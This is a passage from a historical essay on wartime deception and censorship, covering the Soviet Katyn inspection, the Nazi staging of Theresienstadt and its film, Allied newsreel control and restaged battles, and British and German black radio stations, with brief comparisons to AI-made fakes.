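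Melby and Kathleen Harriman each wrote an account, and her father sent both to Washington as enclosures to Harriman (1944), *Investigation by Soviet Authorities of the Massacre of Polish Soldiers*. Soviet doctors showed the party the graves and performed autopsies in front of them. In the evening the commission presented five witnesses under hot film lights. They spoke "as though by rote", Melby wrote, and stumbled when the correspondents questioned them. The commission allowed these questions only reluctantly and through its own members. One witness was asked why the murder of 10,000 Poles upset him so much when the Germans had also killed 135,000 Russians in the area. He replied that killing prisoners of war was an outrageous violation of international law. At midnight officials announced that the train would leave in an hour.

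The commission also displayed items from the dead men's pockets. Most of the dated items, including a copy of the Soviet newspaper Izvestia for 11 April 1940, came from April 1940 or earlier, which supported the German date. A few letters had Moscow postmarks as late as June 1941. Fischer says the visitors were shown planted evidence. The Soviets said there were 11,000 bodies but produced only nine documents dated after May 1940.

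Melby thought the evening was a show and the evidence was badly put together. Kathleen Harriman complained that Soviet officials expected their guests to accept statements as true because the officials said so. Yet both concluded that the Germans were guilty. Harriman was convinced mostly by the methodical way the killers had worked, so she was relying on what she already knew about the Germans. This was a fair guess given their record in Russia, but it had little to do with what she saw at Katyn. Both guests noted that the dead wore topcoats or heavy underwear, which was odd for men supposedly shot in August or September, but this did not change their minds. Harriman later retracted her conclusion before the congressional committee.

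The correspondents raised the problem with the dates. Henry Cassidy, one of the group, told the committee that the Soviets then delayed their official report for a couple of days, he supposed in order to rewrite it. The published version put the killings between September and December, although no Soviet witness had mentioned a date after September. If Cassidy was right, the inspection helped the Soviets repair their story.

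The revised account was still inconsistent. A Soviet witness said that a man had told her in March 1943 about work he had done at the graves the following month. The commission said that the Poles had lived in three camps near Smolensk until the Germans captured them, and that one camp's commander had asked in July 1941 for railway wagons to evacuate the prisoners. Józef Mackiewicz, a Polish writer who had visited Katyn in 1943, asked why, in that case, Stalin and his ministers had spent nearly two years telling the Poles that they did not know where the men were.

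The German and Soviet governments both chose the guests they brought to the forest, and both had a motive for bringing them, but the Germans gave their guests more freedom to investigate. In 1943 foreign doctors did their own autopsies and Polish Red Cross workers handled the bodies. In 1944 Soviet doctors did the autopsies, and Soviet officials chose the witnesses, controlled the questions and decided when the visit ended. The Germans could be more open because the evidence supported their account.

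Soviet prosecutors could not control the witnesses when they brought Katyn before the Nuremberg tribunal in 1946. Their report had blamed a German construction battalion under a Colonel Ahrens. Ahrens testified in court that his unit was a signals regiment and that he had not reached the Katyn forest until November 1941. The judges heard three witnesses from each side, with cross-examination, and announced no decision on who was guilty. The Soviets got no conviction, but the tribunal did not publicly refute their version. The chief American prosecutor, Robert Jackson, later said that nobody had sent him the State Department and army intelligence reports on Katyn, and that the Americans would never have agreed to the charge if they had had adequate evidence of Soviet guilt.

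Moscow kept to Burdenko's version for 46 years. In 1990 Mikhail Gorbachev gave documents that proved Soviet guilt to the Polish government, but blamed Stalin's police chief. The order, dated 5 March 1940 and signed by Stalin, became public only in 1992. The NKVD had shot 21,857 prisoners at Katyn and elsewhere.

### Preparing Theresienstadt

The SS sent more than 140,000 Jews to Theresienstadt between 1941 and 1945. About 34,000 died there, and the SS deported about 88,000 to other ghettos, camps and killing centres, where all but 3,500 died, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Theresienstadt as a Tool of Nazi Propaganda*. The Nazis used Theresienstadt to persuade outsiders that reports of mass murder were false.

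The ICRC first asked to visit Theresienstadt in September 1942. *What did he really see*, by the ICRC historian Palmieri (2026), describes how the Germans refused and then postponed the visit five times between the autumn of 1943 and the summer of 1944. Palmieri says the German Red Cross, which visited in June 1943, thought conditions acceptable. But its representative, Walther Georg Hartmann, had found the ghetto dreadfully overcrowded and its people badly undernourished. He told an ICRC official, who informed Geneva. The ICRC therefore had a more accurate account a year before its own delegate arrived.

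Pressure also came from Denmark, whose officials wanted to see 466 Danish Jews whom the Germans had deported to the ghetto in October 1943. The SS could not show foreigners the place as it was, so it ordered the prisoners to improve it. They repaired roads and laid a lawn and rose bushes in the central square, which had been closed to Jews. They fitted out shops, cafés, a bandstand and a playground. A bank issued worthless money. Signs pointed to the post office and the swimming pool, according to *Embellishment and the visit of the International Committee of the Red Cross* on the Czech Holocaust history site holocaust.cz. A school that opened a month before the visit never held a lesson.

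In May 1944 the SS deported some 7,500 people from Theresienstadt to Auschwitz to make the ghetto look less crowded, choosing many of the sick, elderly and disabled.

The SS planned the delegates' route through Theresienstadt and concentrated on what lay along it. Prisoners redecorated ground-floor rooms in buildings the delegates would walk past. Officials checked the route several times, told prisoners to wear their best clothes and kept disabled people and war veterans off the streets. Because they knew what the visitors would look at, they only had to make that convincing. People later took a similar approach with some AI fakes of the war in Ukraine, designing them to survive a check against maps.

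### What Maurice Rossel reported

The ICRC's delegate, Maurice Rossel, was a young Swiss doctor who had started work in February 1944. He had never dealt with the Nazis' civilian prisoners, and he had always visited prisoner-of-war camps with a more experienced colleague, except at three military hospitals. The head of the ICRC's delegation in Germany, who had led the negotiations, was on holiday. The Germans had wanted Carl Jacob Burckhardt, a famous member of the committee. Palmieri thinks the ICRC expected a show and sent a junior man so that the visit would carry less weight and his superiors would not have to answer for it.

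Rossel toured Theresienstadt on 23 June with two Danish officials and many Nazi ones. The tour took about eight hours, including lunch. The visitors saw a laundry, a bakery, a pharmacy and the bank, and came upon children performing an opera, as if by chance. Paul Eppstein, the head of the Jewish council, gave them false statistics on deaths and food. The Danes could talk to the Danish prisoners, but Rossel had no private interviews with anyone. The ICRC normally insisted on such interviews in prisoner-of-war camps, because every camp had time to prepare for a visit.

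He reported that conditions were acceptable, that some food in the ghetto was not available even in Prague, and that the SS left the Jews free to run their own administration. He also wrote that Theresienstadt was a final camp, from which people were not normally sent elsewhere, although the SS had deported the 7,500 a month earlier. A week before the visit, the BBC's European Service had broadcast that the Germans had gassed 4,000 Czech Jews from Theresienstadt at Birkenau, the killing centre at Auschwitz. The two Danes also failed to uncover the deception, but they expressed sympathy for the prisoners and left open whether the ghetto was a transit camp.

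Palmieri argues that Rossel knew the visit was staged. He cites the astonishment that Rossel repeatedly expressed in the report and the 38 photographs Rossel took. Five of these show a fire drill, and in another many people at an open-air concert are looking at the camera instead of the band. This is possible, but Palmieri infers a lot from a few blurred faces, and in 1979 Rossel refused to take back his report when the film-maker Claude Lanzmann challenged him. Even if he meant it ironically, it would have misled anyone in Geneva who took it literally. Rossel's statement about deportations was false, and the ICRC had the information to check it.

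The SS got little publicity from the visit. Jewish Virtual Library's *ICRC Won't Release Impressions of Theresienstadt* summarises a message of 15 September 1944 in which an American official explained that the ICRC would not publicise its delegate's impressions, partly because the Germans might use them as propaganda. This denied the SS an endorsement, but it also kept the report from people who could have pointed out its errors. Parts of the report leaked to the World Jewish Congress, which protested and asked for another visit. The ICRC left the visit out of its 1946 report on its work in the concentration camps.

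### A film with almost no audience

Hans Günther, the SS officer in Prague who oversaw the ghetto, ordered the film made at Theresienstadt, and his office paid for it. It was not Goebbels's idea. The budget was 35,000 marks, roughly what the propaganda ministry spent every 100 minutes in 1941. The film cost so little because the SS paid neither the director nor the cast, who were all prisoners, and prisoners had already built much of the set for the Red Cross visit.

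Günther hired Aktualita, the Czech newsreel company that Karel Peceny had kept by accommodating the Germans. The first attempt at filming lasted one day, 20 January 1944. The SS held a train with 870 Jews from the Netherlands overnight at a nearby station so the crew could film their arrival in the morning. The SS then stopped the project, for reasons that remain unclear. In *A False Start*, Margry identifies Jindřich Weil as the likely scriptwriter for that day and shows that the crew followed the second of his three surviving scripts. The work was secret from the start. According to the study *Streng geheim* ("Top Secret"), Aktualita's crew had to sign a promise not to talk about it.

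Filming resumed on 16 August under Kurt Gerron, a well-known German Jewish actor and director whom the Nazis had deported to Theresienstadt that February. The crew finished on 11 September. The surviving 23 minutes of the 90-minute film show people playing chess, knitting and watching a football match, and children eating buttered bread. The footage shows no guards, walls or fences, and the yellow stars on people's clothes are the only sign that they are Jews.

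Seventeen days after the filming ended, the SS began deporting about 18,000 people from Theresienstadt to Auschwitz, including many who had appeared in the film. Gerron was on the last train, on 28 October, and the SS murdered him when he arrived.

Aktualita finished the film on 28 March 1945, more than six months after shooting ended and two months after the Red Army reached Auschwitz. The SS showed it privately a few times in April, to ICRC representatives, SS officers and people negotiating over the remaining prisoners. It never reached the public, and in the view of the museum in Washington it had little or no effect on what happened to the prisoners. Historians are still unsure whom Günther wanted to convince.

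The film came too late for its intended audience, whoever they were. If the SS had been able to generate it in a day, it could have sent copies to neutral countries in the summer of 1944, while the ICRC was keeping Rossel's report to itself. The SS would still have had to prepare the ghetto, because Rossel visited it in person.

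## Newsreel censorship in Britain and the United States, 1939–1945

British and American officials could mislead the public by holding film back, because they decided which cameramen could go to the fighting and which of their pictures could be shown. The United States had been at war for 21 months before its government let the public see a photograph of a dead American soldier. Officials in both countries rarely had to build a false scene, as the SS did at Theresienstadt because outsiders were coming to look at it.

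Omission is not always fabrication, since every army hides its plans and a nine-minute newsreel has to leave out nearly everything. It becomes fabrication when somebody selects the pictures to give the audience a false idea of the war, as the German editors did when they left the encirclement at Demyansk out of their coverage of the Russian front. British omissions of this kind, such as the 1941 advice to keep Jews out of atrocity news, did little harm to the country's reputation. Pennell (2023) writes in *Propaganda and the Mobilisation of Consent during the two World Wars* that by 1941 people saw the British media as honest and free, although the media still gave away nothing important to the enemy.

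### How film reached a British cinema

British cinemas sold about 19 million tickets a week in 1939, and each included a newsreel. Movietone, Paramount, Pathe, Gaumont-British and Universal made the newsreels. Each company employed eight or nine cameramen and sound recordists, plus freelancers, according to Learning on Screen's *News on Screen*, a database of British newsreels. Learning on Screen (2025) explains that the government, which had bought a newsreel company in 1917, could not take one over in 1939 because the companies were independent and largely American-owned.

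In 1940, a Pathe cameraman could film a convoy only if the navy agreed to take him. Under a system called the rota, one cameraman filmed at each place, and Pathe and its four rivals shared the film and the cost. Service censors usually saw the film first. Defence Regulation 3 made it an offence to publish information about the forces' movements, condition or operations, and the services could impound film for as long as they liked. Newsreels came out twice a week, so convoy film returned after two months was nearly worthless.

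If the film passed the service censors, Pathe's editor cut it and added commentary, music and the sound of guns. He was supposed to send anything doubtful to the British Board of Film Censors, which acted for the Ministry of Information. Stephenson (2020), in *British Newsreels at War, 1939-45*, explains that sending film to the Board stayed voluntary throughout the war. When a peer called for compulsory censorship in January 1940, Sir Kenneth Clark of the ministry replied that "voluntary good behaviour is notoriously much more valuable than enforced good behaviour". He could be relaxed about this because the services had already censored most of the war footage, and the newsreel producers were largely Conservatives who thought it their duty to help.

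According to Stephenson, the ministry imposed the rota, and the companies resented it because it made their newsreels look alike. Brendan Bracken, the minister of information, said that the companies' trade association had agreed to it (Hansard, 1943). The association's minutes partly support him. *The Newsreel Association of Great Britain and Ireland* (Hulbert, 2002) describes how the five companies agreed ten days into the war to stop poaching each other's customers, and later ran the rota through the association, splitting the cost of lost equipment. The companies probably disliked how similar the rota made their newsreels but liked the money it saved.

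The newsreel companies also censored some material themselves. In 1945, when the government wanted people to see film of the concentration camps, their association asked the ministry not to show the "irreverent" handling of corpses, which probably meant the bulldozers that British troops used at Belsen. A few months later the association asked to film the executions after the Belsen trial.

### The American route

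President Roosevelt created the Office of Censorship in December 1941 under Byron Price, an Associated Press news editor. At home, the office relied on voluntary codes for newspapers and broadcasters. Its *Code of Wartime Practices for American Broadcasters* (1942) asked radio stations to avoid dramas that tried to portray "the horrors of war". In combat zones, censorship was compulsory. Field censors checked photographs, and the War Department in Washington then reviewed them, according to Defense Media Network.

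Stewart's *A Reel Story of World War II* (2015) uses scattered evidence to reconstruct how war footage reached American newsreels. With War Department approval, each of the five American newsreel companies could send two civilian crews to the major fronts. The department combined their film with that of military cameramen, cut what it objected to and gave all the companies copies of the rest. This could take weeks or months, but it was sometimes much faster by the autumn of 1944, when TIME reported that Americans were watching the capture of Aachen when the battle was barely over. In the army photographic company that shot most of those pictures, seven men had been killed, 14 wounded and three captured.

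The Office of War Information (OWI), which Roosevelt set up in June 1942, had limited power over combat film. It reviewed film shot in the United States for a government newsreel, United News, which it sent abroad in 16 languages. Congress cut most of its domestic funding, and by 1944 it operated mainly overseas.

The War Department memorandum *Combat Photography pertaining to Training Subjects* (1944) gives an idea of what the public saw. It complained that cameramen in Europe were sending too little film that could teach soldiers anything. Newsreel footage showed columns of tanks and men on roads, prisoners walking to the rear and villages celebrating.

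### The photograph from Buna

The American government hid all pictures of its own dead in the First World War and did the same at the start of the Second. According to Reason's *Flag-Draped Memories* (2004), which summarises George Roeder's book *The Censored War* (1993), officials feared that such pictures would further weaken support for the war. The news was nearly all bad until mid-1942, and almost a third of Americans favoured some accommodation with Germany. Officials kept the pictures in a secret Pentagon file known as the Chamber of Horrors, according to AbeBooks' description of Roeder's book. Censors could even withhold pictures of wrecked tanks and jeeps, the historian Susan Moeller told the Los Angeles Times for *When Words Weren't Enough*.

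Library of America's *George Strock (1911–1977) and the editors of Life* (2018) attributes the ban to the OWI, but the policy predated the office, whose director, Elmer Davis, helped end it.

George Strock of Life magazine photographed three dead American soldiers on the beach at Buna, in New Guinea, where the battle ended on 22 January 1943. Columbia Journalism Review's *Life and the big picture* (2020) recounts that Life printed 13 pages of his pictures in February, but not that one. The magazine's Washington correspondent, 25-year-old Cal Whipple, then took the photograph from a captain up to a general and then to an assistant secretary, who sent it to the White House.

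Library of America's *From Reporting World War II* (2018) gives the official reasons for the change. Davis told Roosevelt about polls showing that people thought the war was going better than it was. Sales of war bonds had fallen, and more war factory workers were missing shifts. Roosevelt reluctantly agreed, and Life published the photograph on 20 September 1943. Its editors wrote that words could never convey what the men had gone through, but they were also doing what the government wanted. Officials who had hidden the dead because they feared the public would lose heart now showed them because the public seemed too cheerful.

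The evidence that the picture changed anyone's behaviour is thin. Life printed six letters, including one from a reader who had pinned the photograph to a company noticeboard and reported that the share of employees buying bonds from their wages had risen from 55% to 100%. Another reader wrote that pictures of mutilated corpses "make a mockery of sacrifice". The editors chose which letters to print, and the employees may have felt pressured to buy bonds as well as persuaded.

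Many publications refused to print the newly released pictures because they might disturb readers. The censors still withheld pictures of mutilated or emotionally distressed American soldiers, racial conflict at army bases, civilians killed by American weapons, and soldiers who had committed atrocities. The new policy gave Americans a more accurate idea of their army's losses, but not of everything the army did.

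### Battles restaged for the camera

By the end of 1938 the British newsreel companies had promised one another not to include fakes. Within a year they were breaking the promise, because the armed services gave them almost no film of fighting. Len England collected examples for Mass-Observation, a research organisation whose volunteers recorded everyday life. In Mass-Observation's *Faking of Newsreels* (1940), he reports that a regiment marched back and forth over a hill all morning for the cameras, and that soldiers loaded a tank onto a ship for France, then took it off after filming because the ship could not carry tanks.

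Paramount mixed violent action shots with film of crashed bombers and told viewers that this was "what it would have looked like". Some of the audience laughed. Gaumont-British was less open, and its commentary implied that viewers were watching the actual patrol on which an officer had won a medal. England knew of at least one person who believed it. England admitted that he could prove almost nothing, because the companies edited in secret.

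Mass-Observation (1940) reported that observers who watched 56 newsreels between late January and May 1940 found hardly any reconstructions and no evidence of faking. Len England later explained that the real shots had become good enough to use, which suggests that a shortage of genuine film had encouraged the earlier fakes.

Official film-makers faced similar gaps. *Desert Victory* (1943), the British army's film of the campaign in Egypt and Libya, had to show an attack that began at night. In *Tunisian Victory and Anglo-American Film Propaganda in World War II*, Krome (1996) writes that the producer, Roy Boulting, restaged some scenes at Pinewood, a film studio west of London. Roosevelt thought the film was about the best thing anyone had done on the war, and it won an Oscar. It is unclear how many viewers knew that parts of the battle were filmed in a studio.

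*Tunisian Victory* (1944), a joint British and American film, relied on re-enactments filmed in three places. Holmstrom, in a piece also titled *Tunisian Victory*, explains that the Germans had sunk the ship carrying film of the fighting at Casablanca. The Hollywood director Frank Capra, then an army colonel, sent George Stevens to stage scenes with tanks, artillery and infantry on the North African coast for two weeks. John Huston then filmed dummy tanks in the California desert and aircraft in Orlando, Florida, using soldiers who had not yet gone overseas. One soldier, whose letter appears on WW2 Combat Engineers, worked with the man who had done the special effects for *Gone with the Wind*, standing beside the camera and signalling for explosions as men marched up a hill.

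According to Miller (2015), the re-enactments in *Tunisian Victory* angered the British because they credited Americans with some British victories. That was a worse fault than shooting a night attack in a studio, because it misled people about who had won the battles. The film also reached cinemas at least ten months after the campaign ended. It had to compete with *With the Marines at Tarawa*, which showed real American dead filmed by Marine cameramen.

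John Ford's navy film unit had very little footage of the attack on Pearl Harbor, so the cameraman Gregg Toland staged much of the raid for *December 7th* (1943), partly with model ships and studio effects in Hollywood. A shortened version won an Oscar. The film does not label the staged shots, and later documentaries have used them as footage of the real attack. Writers similarly kept accepting the staged minute in *The Battle of the Somme* as real.

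### What audiences thought

In December 1939 Mass-Observation asked 200 people, divided equally by class, age and sex, what they thought of newsreels. More than 60% liked them. Mass-Observation's *Newsreel Report* (1940) says that 6% could not believe what they saw. One young woman complained that the newsreels mentioned "our men not all coming back, but they don't tell you how many don't".

Mass-Observation's *Newsreel Report 3* (1940) compares these answers with a second survey from August 1940. The share who liked newsreels fell from 61.5% to 24.5%, and the share who disliked them rose from 15% to 50%. The complaint that newsreels contained no news rose from 12% to 35%, though it is unclear whether these are percentages of all respondents or only of those who complained. The report does not give the size of the second sample, but chance is unlikely to explain a 37-point drop unless the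 sample was tiny.

Between the two surveys, Germany had conquered Norway, the Low Countries and France, and the British army had escaped from Dunkirk. The newsreels had few pictures of these events. The newsreel companies blamed the armed services, and so did the Ministry of Information, whose repeated requests for access had produced little. Mass-Observation thought that the companies also wasted their chances. The Thursday newsreels issued during the crisis that brought down Neville Chamberlain's government in May 1940 did not mention it.

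The public had asked for some of what the censors and editors did, as many people did not want to see everything. Between May and mid-June 1940, observers saw 16 newsreel items about air-raid damage, mostly in France and Belgium, and audiences reacted to half of them mainly with disgust. One letter writer to a film magazine, quoted in Mass-Observation's *Newsreels (June)* (1940), threatened that wives and mothers would stay away from cinemas. When the bombing of London began in September, the newsreels left out the dead and the maimed. Audiences watched in silence and were often bored.

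Applause is hard to interpret, because Mass-Observation's *Memo on Newsreels* (1940) suggests that people mostly clapped when the commentary prompted them. Censors held up the film of Dunkirk, which gave Pathe time to edit it into a story with older shots of the navy and air force. The audience clapped for a minute of the four-minute item, when the previous record was ten seconds. Two companies showed an air battle as filmed and got little or no applause, while Pathe added stock shots and a rousing ending and got considerably more.

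Yet cinema audiences could also reveal what polls missed, since people could hiss a minister in the dark. Documentary News Letter (1940) reported that polls showed Chamberlain's popularity holding up until a few days before he resigned, while the response to him in newsreels had been declining steadily.

Delay could make genuine film misleading. The Ministry of Information's *First Summary of Films Correspondents' Reports on Newsreels* (1942) draws on 183 reports by 80 volunteers from January and February 1942. Seventeen of them disliked seeing British successes or preparations that the enemy had since undone. In late January, British audiences saw film of the British capturing Bardia, in Libya, while Rommel's troops were advancing again. By late February, German audiences saw a crowd cheer those troops in Benghazi. One or two people groaned when a British newsreel mentioned Singapore, which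 had just fallen.

### What made control cheap

About 45 cameramen and sound recordists worked for the five British companies, not counting freelancers, so a small staff of censors could handle most of what they shot. The companies paid for the film, and audiences paid the cinemas. Leaving out a picture costs nothing (m is zero in the formula), and exposure is unlikely if nobody else had a camera there. The main drawback was that the newsreels were stale and bored people, but cinemas showed them with the main film, so the government kept its audience.

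The Allies quarreled over who would choose the war footage shown to the public. In 1944 General George Marshall, the American army's chief of staff, heard that a joint film committee would let the British decide which combat film Americans saw. Krome (1998), in *The True Glory and the Failure of Anglo-American Film Propaganda*, quotes his demand that the British release no film of American troops until the United States had done so. The committee lost its independence within two months of starting work.

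Governments can no longer control war footage by licensing cameramen, because anyone in a bombed street can film it and publish the footage before a censor knows it exists. For at least the first two years of the Gaza war that began in October 2023, Israel let foreign reporters into Gaza only on escorted visits, but Palestinian journalists and residents published pictures every day. A ban like the wartime one on showing American dead would now probably fail within hours wherever civilians had phones and a connection.

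Governments still control access to places where only soldiers go. They can also cut internet access, as Iran did for most of its people during the war with Israel in June 2025. People can still film during a shutdown, but their footage comes out late, as the impounded convoy film did. Only a few companies sell detailed satellite images, so a government can deal with them much as the ministry dealt with the five newsreel companies. In October 2001 the United States bought exclusive rights to pictures of Afghanistan from Ikonos, a leading commercial satellite, for about $2 million a month.

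An internet shutdown creates a shortage of real footage, as in autumn 1939, when newsreel companies had no fighting to show and faked some. Only five companies could do that then, but now anyone with AI video software can, while people who could film real events have no way to publish.

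## Radio aimed at the enemy, 1939–1945

Censors could keep films out of cinemas, but they could not stop radio signals at the border, so a government with a strong enough transmitter could speak to enemy soldiers and to civilians in their homes. By 1941 the BBC was broadcasting to Germany and occupied Europe under its own name and trying to tell the truth, while secret British stations pretended to be German and mixed lies into real news.

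### Why the BBC reported defeats

The BBC told foreign listeners about British defeats so that they would believe its later reports of victories. A German who had heard the BBC admit a lost battle in 1941 had some reason to trust it when it announced a win in 1943. Hiding defeats would also have been futile, since German radio was sure to announce them.

Doherty's 1998 thesis, *German Wireless Propaganda in English*, quotes J. S. Macgregor, a BBC man on loan to the Ministry of Information, who argued in the autumn of 1939 that asserting the truth was often "more effective than the denial of a lie". Other officials wanted the BBC to rebut every German claim. Macgregor feared that constant rebuttal would spoil the worldwide reputation for reliable news that the BBC had earned by avoiding bias in peacetime. He already had evidence that a more patriotic tone was making some foreign listeners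 doubt the BBC. His argument is close to the formula, in which credibility can be used up or preserved.

*War of the Waves* (Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues, 2020) quotes a British directive of September 1940 that applied the same idea to Italy. It said that Italians had been starved of the truth for seventeen years, so broadcasters should "first and foremost give them facts". But *The war of nerves* (Lo Biundo, 2015) describes how the BBC's efforts to keep up Italians' morale conflicted with its role of speaking for a country at war with them.

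True reports could also come late. In March 1940 a German raid on Scapa Flow, the navy's base in the Orkney Islands, killed the first British civilian to die in an air raid. The BBC had to wait for an Admiralty bulletin and first reported the raid at one o'clock the next afternoon. Germany had been broadcasting its own version since 3.40 that morning, in English, German, Spanish and French.

### The Chief

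Although the BBC was trusted, anyone in Germany who heard "London calling" knew that the enemy was speaking. Rowen (2003), in a talk to a New York military history society, suggests that the Germans who listened were probably already against the Nazis. The secret stations were meant to reach the rest of the German public.

Sefton Delmer, who ran British radio stations that posed as German ones, was a British journalist born in Berlin. He spoke German like a native and had travelled with Hitler's election campaign in 1932. His first station, Gustav Siegfried Eins, went on the air on 23 May 1941. Its speaker called himself "the Chief" and sounded like an old Prussian officer, loyal to Hitler but disgusted by the Nazi party officials around him. A Berliner named Peter Seckelmann, who had left Germany before the war, played the part from a brick house in the English village of Aspley Guise.

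Delmer invented a past and a network for the station. Its first broadcast referred to an earlier one, which made German monitors think they had missed it. The Chief also read out messages to nonexistent stations, such as GS18, in a code that was easy to break. A message might tell Hans to meet Johan at the Odeon cinema on Tuesday afternoon. The security services then had many cinemas to watch, because Germany had hundreds of Odeons.

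The scripts needed accurate detail to be believable. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Seckelmann and other native German speakers got it from interrogations of prisoners of war, German newspapers and broadcasts, resistance agents and the reports of returning bomber crews. The Gestapo assumed the Chief had a mobile transmitter and searched Germany for him.

The broadcasts also fooled American diplomats in Berlin, who told Washington about a strange German officer on the radio. The British apparently did not tell the Americans that they were behind the broadcasts until June 1942. The Chief went off the air after some 700 broadcasts, with shouts and a burst of machine-gun fire staged to suggest that the Gestapo had found him.

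### Soldatensender Calais

Delmer's later stations relied more on entertainment. Atlantiksender, which began broadcasting to German submarine crews in March 1943, played dance music and jazz that the Nazis had banned, and an announcer called Vicky sent the men birthday greetings. A former submarine radio operator wrote many of his own scripts, including tips on how to delay sailing. The staff got news from a teleprinter that the German News Service had left behind in London in 1939 and that still worked.

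About 90% of the airtime was ordinary German news and events, and Delmer told his staff that they "must never lie by accident". Soldatensender Calais ("Soldiers' Station Calais") worked the same way. Smithsonian Magazine quotes Delmer's formula for mixing true and false items: "Cover, dirt, cover, cover, dirt, cover, dirt". The false items slightly exaggerated the speed of Allied advances, the number of German casualties and the food shortages at home.

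Inventing a false news item took only a minute, but to slip it into a broadcast, Delmer needed hours of music and accurate news that German listeners would choose over their own stations. Throwaway news sites now surround their false stories with articles that AI has copied or written.

He also needed a way to reach them. The British government bought a huge transmitter from the American company RCA and named it Aspidistra, after a Gracie Fields song about an enormous pot plant. Nuts & Volts, an electronics magazine, gives the price as £111,800, or an estimated £165,000 with spare parts and site work. The larger sum was about two million marks at the pre-war exchange rate of about 12 marks to the pound, roughly what the German propaganda ministry spent every four days in 1941.

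FCDO Services' *Aspidistra*, an account from a British government agency, explains that the engineer Harold Robin modified the transmitter to change frequency in a fraction of a second. When the main German station, Deutschlandsender, went silent during air raids, Soldatensender Calais could take over its wavelength, and its listeners would hear Delmer's programme without touching the dial. Goebbels wrote in his diary on 28 November 1943 that Soldatensender Calais did "a very clever job of propaganda" and seemed to know exactly what British bombs had destroyed.

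Later the British imitated official German announcements. When the Germans began warning listeners that the enemy was broadcasting counterfeit instructions, the British reportedly began their own counterfeits with the same warning.

The German authorities soon realised that Atlantiksender, which posed as a German station, was British, but they could not stop their sailors from listening to it. Rowen thinks that many listeners also guessed this and kept listening for the music and news. If so, exposing a station's source did it little harm as long as its programmes were better than the alternatives.

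### Germany's false British stations

A month after Germany attacked Poland, Goebbels's ministry set up a section called Bureau Concordia to run secret radio stations. Those aimed at France posed as French, spread rumours of cholera in Paris and told people to take their money out of the banks. They closed a few days after France surrendered. Goebbels gave them much of the credit for the French collapse, but the German army did more to cause it.

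The New British Broadcasting Station (NBBS) was on the air by late February 1940, and British newspapers were writing about it by then. It claimed to speak for a group of British supporters. In the summer of 1940 it praised General Ironside, hoping that he, as a soldier, would know when to stop the war, as Marshal Pétain had in France. Workers' Challenge used coarse working-class English to call for revolution. Concordia also ran a Christian Peace Movement station for pacifists and Radio Caledonia for Scots.

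Estimates of these stations' audiences were low. In July 1940 an official at the Ministry of Information said BBC figures showed that 5% of licence-holders listened to the NBBS. That month the BBC's head of listener research, Robert Silvey, concluded that many people knew of the station but very few listened. One of the BBC's local correspondents reported that some people tuned in to Workers' Challenge "to hear the swear words". A minority thought its politics were starting to appeal too.

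British officials took the NBBS more seriously than the public did. Some believed that its messages were real instructions to a "fifth column" of traitors in Britain, and even Silvey thought this was its purpose. The Gestapo made a similar mistake when it hunted for the Chief. On both sides, the people most clearly deceived by the secret stations were those responsible for detecting conspiracies.

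### What the secret stations achieved

There is little evidence that the secret stations changed what soldiers or civilians did. Rowen says the British destroyed almost all the records at the end of the war, probably to avoid embarrassment, and that most of what remains is anecdote. He relies heavily on books by two men who ran the operations. Prisoners of war were the only large group of German listeners the British could question, but a captured soldier had good reason to tell his interrogators that he had enjoyed their programmes.

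Goebbels's diary shows that Soldatensender Calais worried him, and the Gestapo spent some time searching for the Chief. Neither fact shows that any German surrendered earlier or worked more slowly. Economists have since found ways to measure the effects of some wartime broadcasts, including the BBC's. *The dirty war of Sefton Delmer* (Ball 2024) is therefore too sweeping in its claim that there is virtually no real-world evidence about who wins a propaganda war.

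### Sunspots and the Italian resistance

Gagliarducci and colleagues studied the BBC's broadcasts to Italy between October 1943 and May 1945, when partisans were fighting the German troops and Italian fascists who held the north. Comparing places with good and poor reception would mislead, because northern towns were closer to the British transmitters and had different terrain, which affected the fighting. The researchers instead used changes in reception caused by sunspots.

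The BBC's medium-wave signal reached Italy at night by bouncing off the ionosphere, a layer of the upper atmosphere that the sun charges with electricity. Sunspots disturb this layer, and reception was generally worse in months with many sunspots, though the effect varied by town. Modern software can predict the signal strength in each town each month from the number of sunspots and the transmitters' position, power and frequency. Neither the partisans nor the Germans could influence sunspots, so the changes in reception come close to a natural experiment.

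No monthly record of partisan activity exists for each town, so the study counts violent reprisals and round-ups by German and fascist forces in response to resistance, taken from an Italian and German historical atlas of massacres. It covers 5,873 municipalities and tests whether a town had more of these episodes in months when its signal was better than usual, after accounting for anything that affected every town in the same month.

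On average a town had one such episode every 20 months. Each extra decibel of signal strength added 0.029 episodes a month, more than half the monthly average. The study's headline figure is that a rise of one standard deviation, or 5.4 decibels, added about three times the monthly average. A rise that large is slightly more than the largest change on the study's maps between one March and the next, so the effect in an ordinary month was smaller. About two-thirds of the extra episodes had civilian victims, since villagers, unlike partisans, usually could not hide after an attack.

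BBC broadcasts probably increased violence linked to the resistance because they gave the partisans instructions. News bulletins often ended with phrases such as "The hen laid an egg", which told a particular group that an arms drop was coming or an operation was going ahead. Several findings fit this explanation. Only the current signal mattered. Good reception over the previous two or four months made no difference, though it should have if the broadcasts had gradually won people over. The effect was stronger near the time of liberation, when the Allies most needed the partisans' help. Violence unrelated to the resistance did not rise with the signal.

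The study predicts the signal rather than measuring it, and it has no data on how many people listened in each town. Reprisals are an indirect sign of resistance and may also reflect how brutal the local German unit was, although the comparison within each town removes some of this. The effect is smaller and no longer statistically significant when the sample also includes months far from the fighting.

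Gagliarducci and colleagues also found no link between BBC reception and votes in the elections of 1946, 1948 and 1953, and take this as further evidence that the broadcasts did not change political opinions. But their estimate for the Communist vote in 1946 was 0.3 percentage points per decibel with a standard error of 2.8, so the study could easily have missed a swing of several points.

The BBC may also have helped persuade Germans. Gagliarducci and colleagues cite research on Germany which found that Allied bombing led to more acts of treason and that exposure to the BBC tended to strengthen the effect.

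The evidence for the BBC is therefore much better than for Delmer's stations, but it does not prove that truth persuades better than lies. Nobody has run the same test on Soldatensender Calais, and in Italy the BBC's most useful broadcasts were coded orders rather than news. Broadcasting under its real name still gave the BBC a practical advantage, because partisans waiting in a field for weapons had to know who had sent them there, and a station with a false name could not tell them.

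### Bans and jamming

Germany tried to stop its people from listening to foreign stations. A decree dated 1 September 1939, the day it invaded Poland, made listening punishable by imprisonment at hard labour. People who spread what they had heard could face the death penalty in serious cases. An orange tag on the tuning knob of radio sets reminded owners that listening to foreign stations was a crime against the nation's security.

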